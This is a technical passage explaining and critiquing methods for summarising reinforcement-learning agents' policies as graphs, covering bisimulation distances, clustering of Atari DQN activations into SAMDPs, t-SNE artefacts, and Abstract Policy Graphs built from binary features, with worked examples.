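The original version of the bound had $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator. Abel credits Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) with catching a mistake in the proof and tightening the bound. Their paper, *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, also shows that some loss can be unavoidable, because for any tolerance between 0 and 1 there is a task whose merged version has a best policy that is suboptimal in the original task.

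These bounds are loose too. Abel and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 in their experiments, so no policy can collect more than 20. The bound for action values is then $800\,\varepsilon$, which is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.025. For similar rewards and transitions with 100 groups, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00026. In the experiments, merging often did less harm than the bounds allow. On a ten-state chain, the merged task shrank as the tolerance rose, and the resulting policy stayed optimal. On a taxi task with 626 states, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without making the policy worse, but higher tolerances did make it worse. Abel and colleagues explain that in a task with a goal, losing one critical piece of information can make the goal unreachable. A random task with 100 states allowed no exact merging, and its loss grew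 smoothly with the tolerance.

A person reading a policy graph needs a guarantee about where the agent goes, which a bound on lost reward does not provide. A simple undiscounted guarantee holds if, for every state in a group, the true probability of moving to any set of groups differs from the probability on the graph's arrows by at most $\varepsilon$. The graph's probabilities after $n$ steps are then wrong by at most $n\varepsilon$, since each step adds at most $\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.01 per step, they are off by at most ten percentage points after ten steps. Merging the three $a$ states creates an error of 2/3 in a single step, because the graph shows a 1/3 chance of $a_2$ leading to $b_2$ when the true probability is 1.

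### Distances for one policy

The original distance takes the maximum over all actions, which can make it very large for states that are equally good. In an example from *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, two states have the same optimal value, but the best action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. The distance between them is as large as the value itself. Castro's version for a fixed policy $\pi$ drops the maximum:

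$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big)$$

Here $R_\pi(s)$ is the average reward for following the policy in $s$. Castro proves that two states' values under the policy never differ by more than this distance. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, each state has a single successor, and the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two successors.

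This version describes the agent's own behaviour, but it still compares rewards. To compare actions, we could replace the reward difference with 1 when the agent acts differently in the two states and 0 when it acts the same. In the eight-state example, again with weights 0.1 and 0.9, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are still 0.81 apart, but $b_2$ and $h$ are now 0.1 apart instead of zero. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they belong to the same one of the six groups that partition refinement found. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) proposes a distance that can compare either rewards or actions.

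### Learning the distance with a network

A table of distances for every pair of video-game screens would be too large to fill in, so Castro trained a neural network to estimate the distance between two states. For each pair, the training target is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the next two states, which an older copy of the network estimates. This method works only when the environment is deterministic.

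*Deep bisimulation for control* (DBC), which Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead trains an encoder that turns each image into a point. Training adjusts the points until the distance between any two matches the bisimulation distance between their states. In principle, k-means could then group states by future reward and behaviour. To avoid solving transport problems, DBC assumes that the next state follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because the transport distance between two Gaussians has a simple formula.

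*MICo* (2021) avoids that assumption by sampling. It takes one observed next state from each of the two states and averages the distance between them over many samples. As a result, a state can be at a nonzero distance from itself, whereas its Wasserstein distance from itself is always zero. Suppose a state $x$ leads to $g$ or $h$ with equal probability, under the same rewards and weights as before. Two independent samples from $x$ differ half the time, so $x$ is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ from itself. It is also 0.45 from $b_1$, which always leads to $g$.

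Rare rewards cause a more serious failure. If every reward in the data is zero, an encoder that maps all states to the same point satisfies the training target perfectly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DBC is prone to such collapses and also to the opposite problem, exploding distances. Even the exact distance for one policy has this weakness. The player on the frozen lake who follows the merged graph's predictions always ends up in a hole and never collects a reward, so all the squares on its path, including the hole, are at distance zero from one another. The distance therefore merges the player's entire behaviour into one node, even though people would particularly want to understand an agent that always fails.

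### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two further faults. The usual definition of the reward difference prevents the distance from representing some distinct situations. The weights on rewards and next states are also fixed, although the importance of each varies across tasks and stages of training. Their revised distance compares state-action pairs and adapts the weights. They report good results on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

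A larger study raises doubts about whether the learned distances do much at all. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five methods on 370 combinations of task and distraction, such as random noise or a video playing behind a simulated robot. They measured how well each encoder ignored the distraction by comparing two average distances: $P$, between observations that differ only in the distraction, and $N$, between observations picked at random. Their score is

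$$\frac{N - P}{N + P}$$

A perfect encoder scores 1. The score measures something close to what a summary needs, since a graph should not have separate nodes for the same situation shown against different backgrounds.

DBC collected the least reward of all the methods. On one task, making a simulated figure run, it scored 24 out of 1,000, while a standard learning algorithm with no distance measure scored 635. Adding a common normalisation step raised DBC's score to 343. Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders on the distance alone to isolate its effect. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next output. Adding the distance to that prediction task generally did not help. Luo and colleagues also point out gaps between theory and practice. For example, the distance is supposed to describe the current policy, but the methods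 estimate it from stored experience from earlier versions of the policy.

### No summaries for people yet

No published policy graph or other summary for human readers appears to group states by these distances. Researchers have used them to help agents learn. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) merges states by a distance for one policy, but does so to improve that policy. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses such a distance to guide exploration.

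The closest thing to a summary is a plot in Castro's paper of the learned distance between the first frame of a trained agent's *Space Invaders* game and each of the next 500 or so. The distance was low whenever a game or level began and peaked when the agent destroyed an alien. The frames furthest from the start typically came when the agent was about to be killed. The plot highlights moments that a viewer would probably find important, but it does not group states or show transitions between groups, and Castro did not test whether it helped anyone understand the agent.

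## Clustering the activations of Atari-playing networks (2016)

Three years before Castro's *Space Invaders* plot, four researchers at the Technion published three papers on graphs of Atari-playing agents. The researchers measured the distance between states using the activations of the agent's network rather than rewards and transitions.

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN receives the last few frames of the game and estimates the action value of every possible move. The agent then makes the move with the highest estimate. The last layer before the output has 512 units, and the network computes its action values from their activations.

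In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) first explored the activations by hand. They drew every state as a point on a map, coloured the map by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and clicked on points to see the screen. This was slow and required experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated the grouping of states and drew a graph on top of the map. Their model, the SAMDP, merges states into clusters and sequences of actions into skills. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) describe an early version as work in progress.

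### From activations to a graph

Building an SAMDP takes six steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record 120,000 game states. For each one, keep the 512 activations and the network's estimate of the state's value.
2. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method of drawing maps that tries to keep close neighbours together.
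4. Add the value estimate as a third coordinate, and rescale all three to the same spread.
5. Group the points with a version of k-means that takes time into account.
6. Count the agent's moves between clusters, ignoring visits shorter than two steps, and delete every arrow with a probability below 0.1.

Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the states, so an agent can appear to flicker between clusters. The new version assigns the state at time $t$ to the cluster whose centre $\mu_i$ is closest to a whole window of the run, from $w$ steps before to $w$ steps after:

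$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=-w}^{w} \lVert x_{t+j} - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

This sum equals $2w+1$ times the squared distance from the window's average to the centre, plus a term that is the same for every centre. So the rule smooths the run with a moving average, then assigns each point to the nearest centre. Suppose five successive points lie at 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 on a line, and the cluster centres are at 0 and 5. Ordinary k-means puts the third point in the second cluster. With $w = 1$, the average around that point is 2, which is nearer to 0, so all five points share a cluster. The resulting graph is easier to read but omits the one-step event.

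The last step removes more information because it drops infrequent moves, even if they are fatal. A missing arrow on the frozen lake meant that the agent could not make that move, but in an SAMDP the agent may still make it 9% of the time.

An arrow in an SAMDP stands for a *skill*, which is everything the agent does between entering one cluster and entering another. Each skill has an average length and an average discounted reward, calculated from the recorded runs. The lengths partly correct a fault in the graph of the lake, where a trip of at least three moves seemed possible in one. The arrows do not show the agent's actions, and Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the model offers little information about how the agent behaves within a skill.

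### Where the percentages come from

A skill always ends in the cluster that defines it, so the percentages on the arrows out of a cluster show how often the agent "chooses" each skill. The Atari emulator is deterministic, and so is the agent, apart from a 5% rate of random moves. The apparent randomness in these choices comes largely from merging different states into one cluster, as in the eight-state example. Zahavy and colleagues write that a cluster "may contain more than one 'real' state and therefore more than one skill".

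The random moves also add up, so a skill of 20 steps has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of including at least one. If an arrow has a probability of 60%, a reader can't tell whether the other 40% is due to random moves or to the cluster containing two situations that the agent handles differently. Recording the agent without random moves would settle this, but a deterministic agent in a deterministic game might then play the same run every time.

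### Choosing among candidate graphs

Different settings give different graphs, so the researchers built many and scored each by four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | difference between the graph's value for each cluster and the network's average estimate there | low |
| Inertia | squared distances from points to their cluster centres | low |
| Intensity factor | steps that stay in a cluster, relative to steps that leave | high |
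| Entropy | uncertainty about the next cluster, weighted by cluster size | low |

(*Graying the black box* turns the intensity factor upside down and looks for a low one, which comes to the same thing.) With $|C_i|$ states in cluster $i$ and a probability $P_{ij}$ of moving from $i$ to $j$, the entropy is

$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

It is zero if every cluster has only one possible successor. Low entropy therefore favours graphs with little false randomness.

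The search covered 15 to 25 clusters and windows of $w = 1$ to 7, or 77 combinations. Zahavy and colleagues used this range of clusters because they found larger graphs too cumbersome for people to read and smaller ones too simple. They ranked the combinations on each of the four criteria and chose the one with the best worst rank, so a graph ranked ninth on all four would beat one ranked first on three and fortieth on the other. The criteria conflict, since a wider window leads to longer stays but more scattered clusters.

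None of the four criteria compares actions, so a cluster in which the agent goes left half the time and right half the time could score well on all of them if its states have similar values and lead to the same place. The papers do not measure fidelity, which would be hard because the graph does not predict single actions.

### A sign error in the value formula

To calculate the value error, we need the value that the graph implies for each cluster. An agent in cluster $i$ moves to cluster $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. On the way it collects a discounted reward $R_{ij}$ over $k_{ij}$ steps, and then it has the value of cluster $j$ ahead of it, discounted by those steps:

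$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} v_j\right)$$

This is the Bellman equation for the graph. Write $r_i$ for the average reward $\sum_j P_{ij}R_{ij}$, and $M$ for the matrix with entries $\gamma^{k_{ij}}P_{ij}$. Then $v = r + Mv$. Moving $Mv$ to the left gives $(I - M)v = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so

$$v = (I - M)^{-1} r$$

All three papers print this formula with a plus sign, as $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$. This solves $v = r - \gamma^k P v$, which subtracts future rewards instead of adding them. Suppose two clusters always lead to each other, each skill earns a reward of 1, and the discount over a skill's length is 0.9. The correct value of each cluster is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, but the printed formula gives $1/1.9$, or about 0.53.

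The sign is probably a misprint. The papers' rule for picking the best skill correctly adds the discounted future value. The papers also report graph values very similar to the network's estimates, and the printed formula would be unlikely to produce such values.

### When position is not enough

Zahavy and colleagues use a small gridworld to show why the choice of representation matters. An agent fetches a ball and returns to its starting point, and each state consists of the agent's coordinates and whether it has reached the ball. The routes out and back overlap, so clusters based on position mix the two legs of the trip.

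A small example shows how clustering can misrepresent an agent's behaviour. In a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, the agent starts in square 0 and the ball is in square 5. The agent takes five steps right and five steps left, then stops. Squares 0 to 2 form one cluster and squares 3 to 5 another. Each run moves from the first cluster to the second once and ends in the first cluster once, so the graph gives each of these a 50% chance from there. According to the graph, half of all runs end before the agent reaches the ball, and a quarter fetch it more than once, but every run actually fetches it exactly once. Predicting the most common action in each cluster would be right on only six of the ten steps.

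To separate the two legs, Zahavy and colleagues reflect the return journey. If $L$ is the width of the maze, they use

$$\phi(x,y) = \begin{cases}(x,y) & \text{before reaching the ball}\\ (2L-x,\,y) & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

In the corridor, $L = 6$. The way out keeps positions 0 to 4 and the way back takes positions 7 to 12, so the whole trip becomes a walk in one direction. We can now divide it into four clusters: 0 to 2, 3 to 4, 7 to 9, and 10 to 12. Each cluster always leads to the next, and the agent takes only one action in each. K-means can now separate the two legs, which it previously mixed.

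A person had to know that reaching the ball mattered, but Zahavy and colleagues argue that for Atari games the DQN learns a suitable representation by itself. The argument has some merit, because a network that sends the agent right on the way out and left on the way back can't have identical activations in both cases. But k-means can separate the two cases only if their activations are far apart, and training the network to estimate action values does not guarantee that.

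### Tunnels, divers and bonus bricks

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces above it and destroys bricks without risk of being lost. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left. Once the agent enters these clusters, it does not leave until the tunnel is complete, and every route out passes through one small region of the map. It then moves among four other clusters, most of them distinguished by whether the ball is above or below the bricks. A clip could show the agent digging, but learning that it always finishes the tunnel before leaving requires looking at all the runs.

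One of these four clusters comes from a bug in the emulator that lets the ball pass through a nearly finished tunnel. The network gives these states the same high values as those with a complete tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the representation reflects the dynamics of the game and not only its pixels. They also found a weakness in the agent by colouring the map by time. When few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states, bouncing the ball in a fixed pattern that hit none of them.

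In *Seaquest*, a submarine shoots enemies, collects divers, and must surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts, and the map helped to explain why. It had separate regions for states with a collected diver, but the network did not value these states more highly. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. A few single frames suggested how the agent neglected divers. Zahavy and colleagues marked the pixels in these frames that most affected the value estimate. In one frame, the network responded to a diver, but the agent shot at it as if it were an enemy. In another, the network did not respond to the diver at all.

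The version of *Pacman* that Zahavy and colleagues used has a bonus brick in each corner. The agent collected these in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In one cluster, the agent hid from the ghosts in the top left corner. Another cluster held the states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible, yet the network gave them a lower value than other states. They attribute this to the training method, which caps every reward at 1, so the box counted for no more than an ordinary brick.

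The researchers made most of these discoveries by exploring the map by hand, using features designed for each game. The automatic graph for *Breakout* recovered most of the same structure. When Ben Zrihem and colleagues displayed the average screen of each cluster, a cluster with one main exit clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel, while two clusters with several exits had confusing pictures. A blurred picture is a useful warning sign because we would expect one from a cluster that merges different situations, and a reader can spot it without statistics. But the papers did not test whether anyone besides the researchers could understand the graphs, and a user test of this kind of graph came only years later.

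### Comparison with random clusters

Baram and colleagues compared the graphs chosen for *Breakout* and the other games with 10,000 graphs made from random clusters. None of the random graphs scored better on any criterion.

This is a weak test, because almost any method that keeps consecutive states together would beat random clustering. If we assign states to 20 clusters at random, two consecutive states share a cluster only about 5% of the time, so the agent seems to jump around constantly. The graph has a further advantage on value error, because the network's value estimate is one of the three coordinates that define the clusters. A harder test would compare the graph with one based on something other than the network's activations, such as k-means on screen pixels.

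In another test, the researchers used the graph's values to find the best exit from each cluster. For most clusters, runs in which the agent took that exit more often had higher scores. The graph's values therefore carry some information about how well a run will go, and the researchers used this kind of information in their last experiment.

### The eject button

The idea was that an operator could take over from an agent when it was about to do badly. The researchers built an SAMDP from 100 runs. They then estimated its transition probabilities twice, once from the runs with the highest scores ($T^+$) and once from those with the lowest ($T^-$). In 60 new runs, they assigned each state to the nearest cluster and watched the sequence of clusters $c_1, c_2, \dots$ They pressed "eject" as soon as the sequence became more likely under the bad runs than under the good ones:

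$$\prod_t T^-(c_{t+1} \mid c_t) > \prod_t T^+(c_{t+1} \mid c_t)$$

The table gives the average score of all the runs and of those that the rule did not eject:

| Game | All runs | Runs not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5641 | 6780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

The average rose from 293 to 400 because the rule excluded low-scoring runs. Baram and colleagues call this a performance improvement, but the agent did not play any better. In the same way, dropping the worst of four runs that score 100, 200, 300 and 400 raises the average from 250 to 300. Since a *Breakout* score cannot be negative, the rule must have excluded at least 16 of the 60 runs to raise the average that much.

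The experiment shows that the order in which the agent visits the clusters helps predict its final score, at least in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*. If the rule had ejected runs at random, the average score would have stayed about the same. The gain in *Pacman* is small enough that it could easily be luck. A set of clips contains no transition probabilities, so it could not support such a rule.

The averages don't measure how early the warnings came. A rule that ejects a run just before the agent loses would raise the average as much as one that gives an operator time to act. To show better performance, someone would have to take over after each ejection and play to the end, and the final scores of all 60 runs would have to go up.

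### Can we trust clusters on a t-SNE map?

Baram and colleagues admit that the skills are "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method used". Researchers have since learned much more about the artefacts of t-SNE, which arise before the clustering.

The algorithm first works out how close each point is to the others in the original data. The weight that point $i$ gives to point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

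The algorithm sets each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the *perplexity*, and Baram and colleagues set it to 30. The algorithm then moves the points on the plane until their closeness there matches these weights as well as possible.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The top of the fraction and every term at the bottom shrink by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 makes the squared distances 1,001 and 1,009, and the distances themselves then differ by only 0.4%.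 Both datasets produce the same maps, so we can't judge from a wide gap on a map how separate two groups of states are. The cancellation is no longer exact if PCA is applied first, as it was for the Atari agents, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different degrees of clustering.

A map can also split continuous data into separate groups. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue. The cells form a continuous path from young to old, but t-SNE showed them as separate clusters. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found that t-SNE cut a smooth rolled-up sheet of points in two. They also moved one point gradually from the centre of one group to the centre of another. Just before halfway,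 moving it another 1% of the distance made it jump across the map. An agent's run is often a gradual path too, so a false break would add an extra node to the graph and make it seem that the agent had switched skills when it hadn't.

The opposite error, merging states that are far apart, does more harm because it creates false randomness and hides differences in behaviour. Some merging is unavoidable. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove that if many points lie at random on a high-dimensional sphere, any flat map places most of them very close to some point that was not close originally. Real activations have more structure than this, but unusual ones are at particular risk of being merged with others. Liu and colleagues gave pictures of textures to a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. On a t-SNE map of its activations, some textures landed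 inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In financial data, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed 50 fraudulent users in with 5,000 ordinary ones, while PCA mostly kept them apart. If an agent occasionally does something bizarre, the map may well place those states in an ordinary cluster, where people will miss them.

t-SNE can also produce different maps of the same dataset. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, show that for symmetrical data, if two conjectures hold, there are infinitely many arrangements at which the algorithm stops making adjustments. Some of these contain clusters that are not in the data. Small changes to the data can also alter the map. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), adding noise changed the shapes of paths on a t-SNE map, and duplicating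 outliers changed its clusters. The search for the best SAMDP varied the number of clusters and the window but not the map, so it could not detect this instability.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend clustering the data in more dimensions and using the two-dimensional map only for display. Zahavy and colleagues tried using the activations without t-SNE, but preferred the map because it was fast and gave "nice results". Their preference is understandable, since distances between points with hundreds of coordinates tend to be nearly equal, which makes clustering difficult. Clustering on the 50 coordinates left after PCA would be a reasonable compromise. Repeating the process with several maps would also show which clusters persist.

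Some of the Atari findings do not depend on the map. The researchers could check the tunnel and the order of the bonus bricks against the game, using the positions of the missing bricks and when the agent collected each bonus. They had no such check on the boundaries between clusters or the percentages between them.

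## Building a policy graph from binary features (2017 to 2019)

A cluster of network activations has no readable description, so the Atari researchers had to look at screens to find out what its states had in common. The alternative is to describe every state from the start with yes-or-no features that people already understand, such as "the robot is holding a part". Each group of states then has a description in the same terms.

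### Asking a robot when it acts

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets people question a robot they work with. An operator picks the predicates and actions that matter for the job. The system then observes the robot at work and builds a model of which actions the robot takes in which states. To answer a question such as "When do you do X?", the system collects the states in which the robot does X, looks for a short logical formula that is true in those states and false in the others, and turns the formula into a sentence. The method works for hand-written control code as well as for reinforcement learning, with or without a neural network.

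An operator could describe the frozen lake with three predicates: there is a hole directly below, the player is in the top row, and the player is at the left edge. The agent goes up in squares 1, 2, 3 and 8. A short answer to "When do you go up?" is "when there is a hole directly below me, or when I am in the top row and not at the left edge". This is correct for all eleven squares. But the operator can't use the same predicates to answer "When do you go left?", because all three are false in squares 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14. The agent goes left in two of these squares, down in two and right in one, and no formula built from the chosen predicates can distinguish the five squares.

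Finding the shortest formula is also slow when there are many predicates. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives a worst-case running time that grows roughly as $3^n$ for $n$ predicates in total. With 10 predicates, $3^n$ is about 59,000, and with 20 it is about 3.5 billion. One version of this extension considers only the predicates relevant to the question. In a rescue task, its answer about helping a victim left out fires and obstacles, and it included cooperation between the agents that the unrestricted version missed.

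Each answer covers one kind of action. A person also needs the transitions to know what the agent does next or whether it ever loops.

### Splitting states by importance

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build a whole graph from binary features. They call it an *Abstract Policy Graph*. Their algorithm needs a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, an estimate of each state's value, and a set of recorded transitions. It works as follows:

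1. Discard every transition in which the agent took an action that its current policy would not take. (Recordings from training contain many of these.)
2. Put the remaining states into groups, one for each action.
3. Compute the importance of every feature in every group.
4. Find the largest importance anywhere. If it is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, split that group in two by that feature and go back to step 3.
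5. Once no importance is above the threshold, draw the arrows. The weight on an arrow from one group to another is the share of the first group's transitions that lead to the second.

Each node then has an exact description, made up of its action and the features the algorithm used to split it off. In one published example, a node contains every state in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and the node's action is to make item 1.

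All transitions that end a run lead to a single "end" node. On the frozen lake, this would merge the goal with the holes, so a reader could not tell whether the agent wins.

Topin and Veloso would ideally group states from which the agent has roughly the same chance of taking each action at every future step. This condition is looser than bisimulation. For example, suppose the agent goes left twice or right twice with equal probability from one state, and left then right or right then left with equal probability from another. Each action has a 50% chance at both steps from either state, so the two states would be grouped even though their action sequences differ. Checking this condition still requires predicting the whole future from every state, so Topin and Veloso compare values instead. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them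 alike.

The importance measure comes from Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*. For a group $c$ and a yes-or-no feature $f$,

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of states in the group where the feature is false, and $q_0$ is the average value of those states. Likewise, $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the share and average value of the states where the feature is true. The algorithm ignores the sign.

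The square root appears because importance is a standard deviation. Replace each state's value with the average for all states in the group that share its answer on $f$. The group's overall average is $p_0q_0 + p_1q_1$, so states without the feature differ from it by $p_1(q_0-q_1)$ and states with the feature by $p_0(q_0-q_1)$. The variance is therefore

$$p_0\,p_1^2(q_0-q_1)^2 + p_1\,p_0^2(q_0-q_1)^2 = p_0\,p_1(q_0-q_1)^2$$

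since $p_0 + p_1 = 1$.

With $|F|$ features and $N$ transitions, the algorithm takes time at most proportional to $|F|^2 N$. One pass through a group's transitions gives the importance of every feature, so the work for each group is proportional to the number of features times the number of transitions in the group. After a split, the chosen feature has the same value throughout each new group and can't cause another split there, so no transition goes through more than $|F|$ splits. Doubling the number of features multiplies the time bound by four, whereas it squares the worst-case time for finding a shortest formula.

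### A factory with four items

To test the method, Topin and Veloso invented *PrereqWorld*, a simplified factory in which the agent has to make item 1. Some items require others, and the agent can hold only one of each. Making an item usually uses up its prerequisites, but each one is kept with probability $\rho$. The reward is $-1$ for every step except the one that makes item 1, and there is no discounting.

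Topin and Veloso print one instance in full, with four items and $\rho = 0$. Items 1 and 2 both require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. An agent with no items makes item 4, uses it to make item 3, makes another item 4, and then makes item 1. Item 2 is useless. The best policy covers eight states:

| Items held | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none, or 2 | make 4 | −3 |
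| 4, or 2 and 4 | make 3 | −2 |
| 3, or 2 and 3 | make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4 | make 1 | 0 |

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in action value between the best action and the second best. A wasted action adds one step, so $\varepsilon = 1$.

We begin with one group for each action that the agent takes. The two states in which it makes item 3 have equal values, as do the two in which it makes item 1, so every feature has zero importance in those groups. The "make 4" group has four states. Let each appear once in the recordings. Item 2 has zero importance, because the average value is −2 with or without it. For item 3, the averages are −3 without it and −1 with it:

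$$|I_3| = |-3 - (-1)| \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$$

The printed algorithm splits a group only if the importance is strictly above the threshold, so it stops here with three nodes:

| From | Next step |
|---|---|
| Make 4 | make 3 50%, make 1 50% |
| Make 3 | make 4 100% |
| Make 1 | end 100% |

Nothing in this task is random, and an agent with no items always needs four actions to finish. The graph assigns that correct sequence a probability of only 1/4 and gives the agent a 50% chance of finishing in two actions. Fidelity is still 100%, as it always is for the recorded states, because the algorithm starts by separating states by action.

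With a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm splits the "make 4" group by item 3. The four nodes then form a chain in which every arrow has probability 1. The graph reduces eight states to four nodes without any loss, and the absence of item 2 from the descriptions shows that it doesn't matter.

This result is odd for the published threshold, because Topin and Veloso report that their graphs consistently predicted the right actions in tasks without randomness, and every arrow in their printed eight-item graph has probability 1. The printed rule does not produce such a graph on their own four-item instance. Their experiments may have used a slightly different rule or a lower threshold.

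### Tests with up to a billion states

For the larger tests, Topin and Veloso generated prerequisites at random and averaged results over 100 instances of each size. They first tested how well a graph built from some of the states identifies the features that matter in each state. With 15 items (32,768 states), the graphs correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time when the algorithm saw 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when it saw 80%. The 98.7% figure was the same with and without randomness.

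The method clearly generalises beyond the states it has seen, but the percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many features are important in a typical state. If only three of the 15 were important, a person could get 80% right by calling every feature unimportant.

The second test checked the graph's arrows, which fidelity does not measure. Topin and Veloso used the graph to predict the agent's action several steps ahead and compared the predictions with the true probabilities. In random tasks, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps, without a sharp drop. They concluded that the Markov assumption is reasonable and attributed the decline to averaging the transition probabilities within each group. Few papers on policy graphs test predictions over several steps. However, a graph that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in uncommon situations, which may be the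 ones a person most needs to know about.

Topin and Veloso also counted the nodes in graphs for tasks with 5 to 30 items, which have between 32 and 1,073,741,824 states. The number of states doubles with each added item, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They suggest that graph size depends mainly on how many actions the task takes. They had kept that number close to twice the number of items, so it rose only from about 10 to about 60. A smaller graph is not necessarily better, since the factory's three-node graph is smaller than the four-node graph because it merges states that should be separate.

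The graphs were small even though they were built from large samples. The algorithm processed half of the non-terminal states, or about 268 million transitions for 30 items. Its running time is proportional to the number of transitions, which here doubled with each added item.

Topin and Veloso computed the agents' policies by *value iteration*, which keeps updating the value of every state until the values stop changing. The policies were therefore optimal and the values essentially exact. None of the agents was a neural network, whose value estimates contain errors that could cause false splits or hide real differences. Topin and Veloso also never tested an agent with a fault, although finding faults is one of the main reasons to draw such a graph.

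The 2019 paper has no results from human readers, though a user study was under way. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the number of nodes is only indirect evidence that people can understand a graph. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) later used graphs of this kind as the baseline in a study with 20 participants.

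### Differences that cancel out

The algorithm evaluates one feature at a time, so it can miss a difference that depends on two features together. Suppose a faulty warehouse robot loads red and blue parcels onto red and blue trucks, ignoring the colours. The job is finished if the parcel and truck match, but otherwise the robot has to spend ten more steps taking the parcel off and finding the right truck.

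| Parcel | Truck | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | load | 0 |
| red | blue | load | −10 |
| blue | red | load | −10 |
| blue | blue | load | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average value is −5 for both red and blue parcels, so the colour of the parcel has zero importance. The colour of the truck has zero importance for the same reason. The algorithm therefore leaves all four states in one node, however low the threshold. In the graph, loading leads to the end half the time and to unloading the other half, so the mistake looks random even though the robot makes it every time the colours differ.

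Topin and Veloso argue that if a group contains states that the agent treats differently, at least one feature should have high importance. This example shows that this isn't always true. The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. If 40% of the cases are red parcels with red trucks and the other three combinations make up 20% each, both features have an importance of 0.82, which is still below a threshold of 1.

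One fix is to add combined features. Zien and colleagues apply their measure to features such as "these two variables differ", and here "the colours differ" would have an importance of $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. But 15 features form 105 pairs, and including them all would multiply the bound on running time by 64. The method could also still miss a value that depends on three features at once. It takes less computation to check the spread of values in each finished group. The values of the loading states have a standard deviation of 5, from which a reader could tell that the node mixes different situations, but not which features to split it by.

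### Rare features

Suppose there are 1,000 states in which the robot drives forward, and in ten of them its gripper is damaged. The average value is −2 with a working gripper and −12 with a damaged one. The importance of the damage is

$$10 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.995$$

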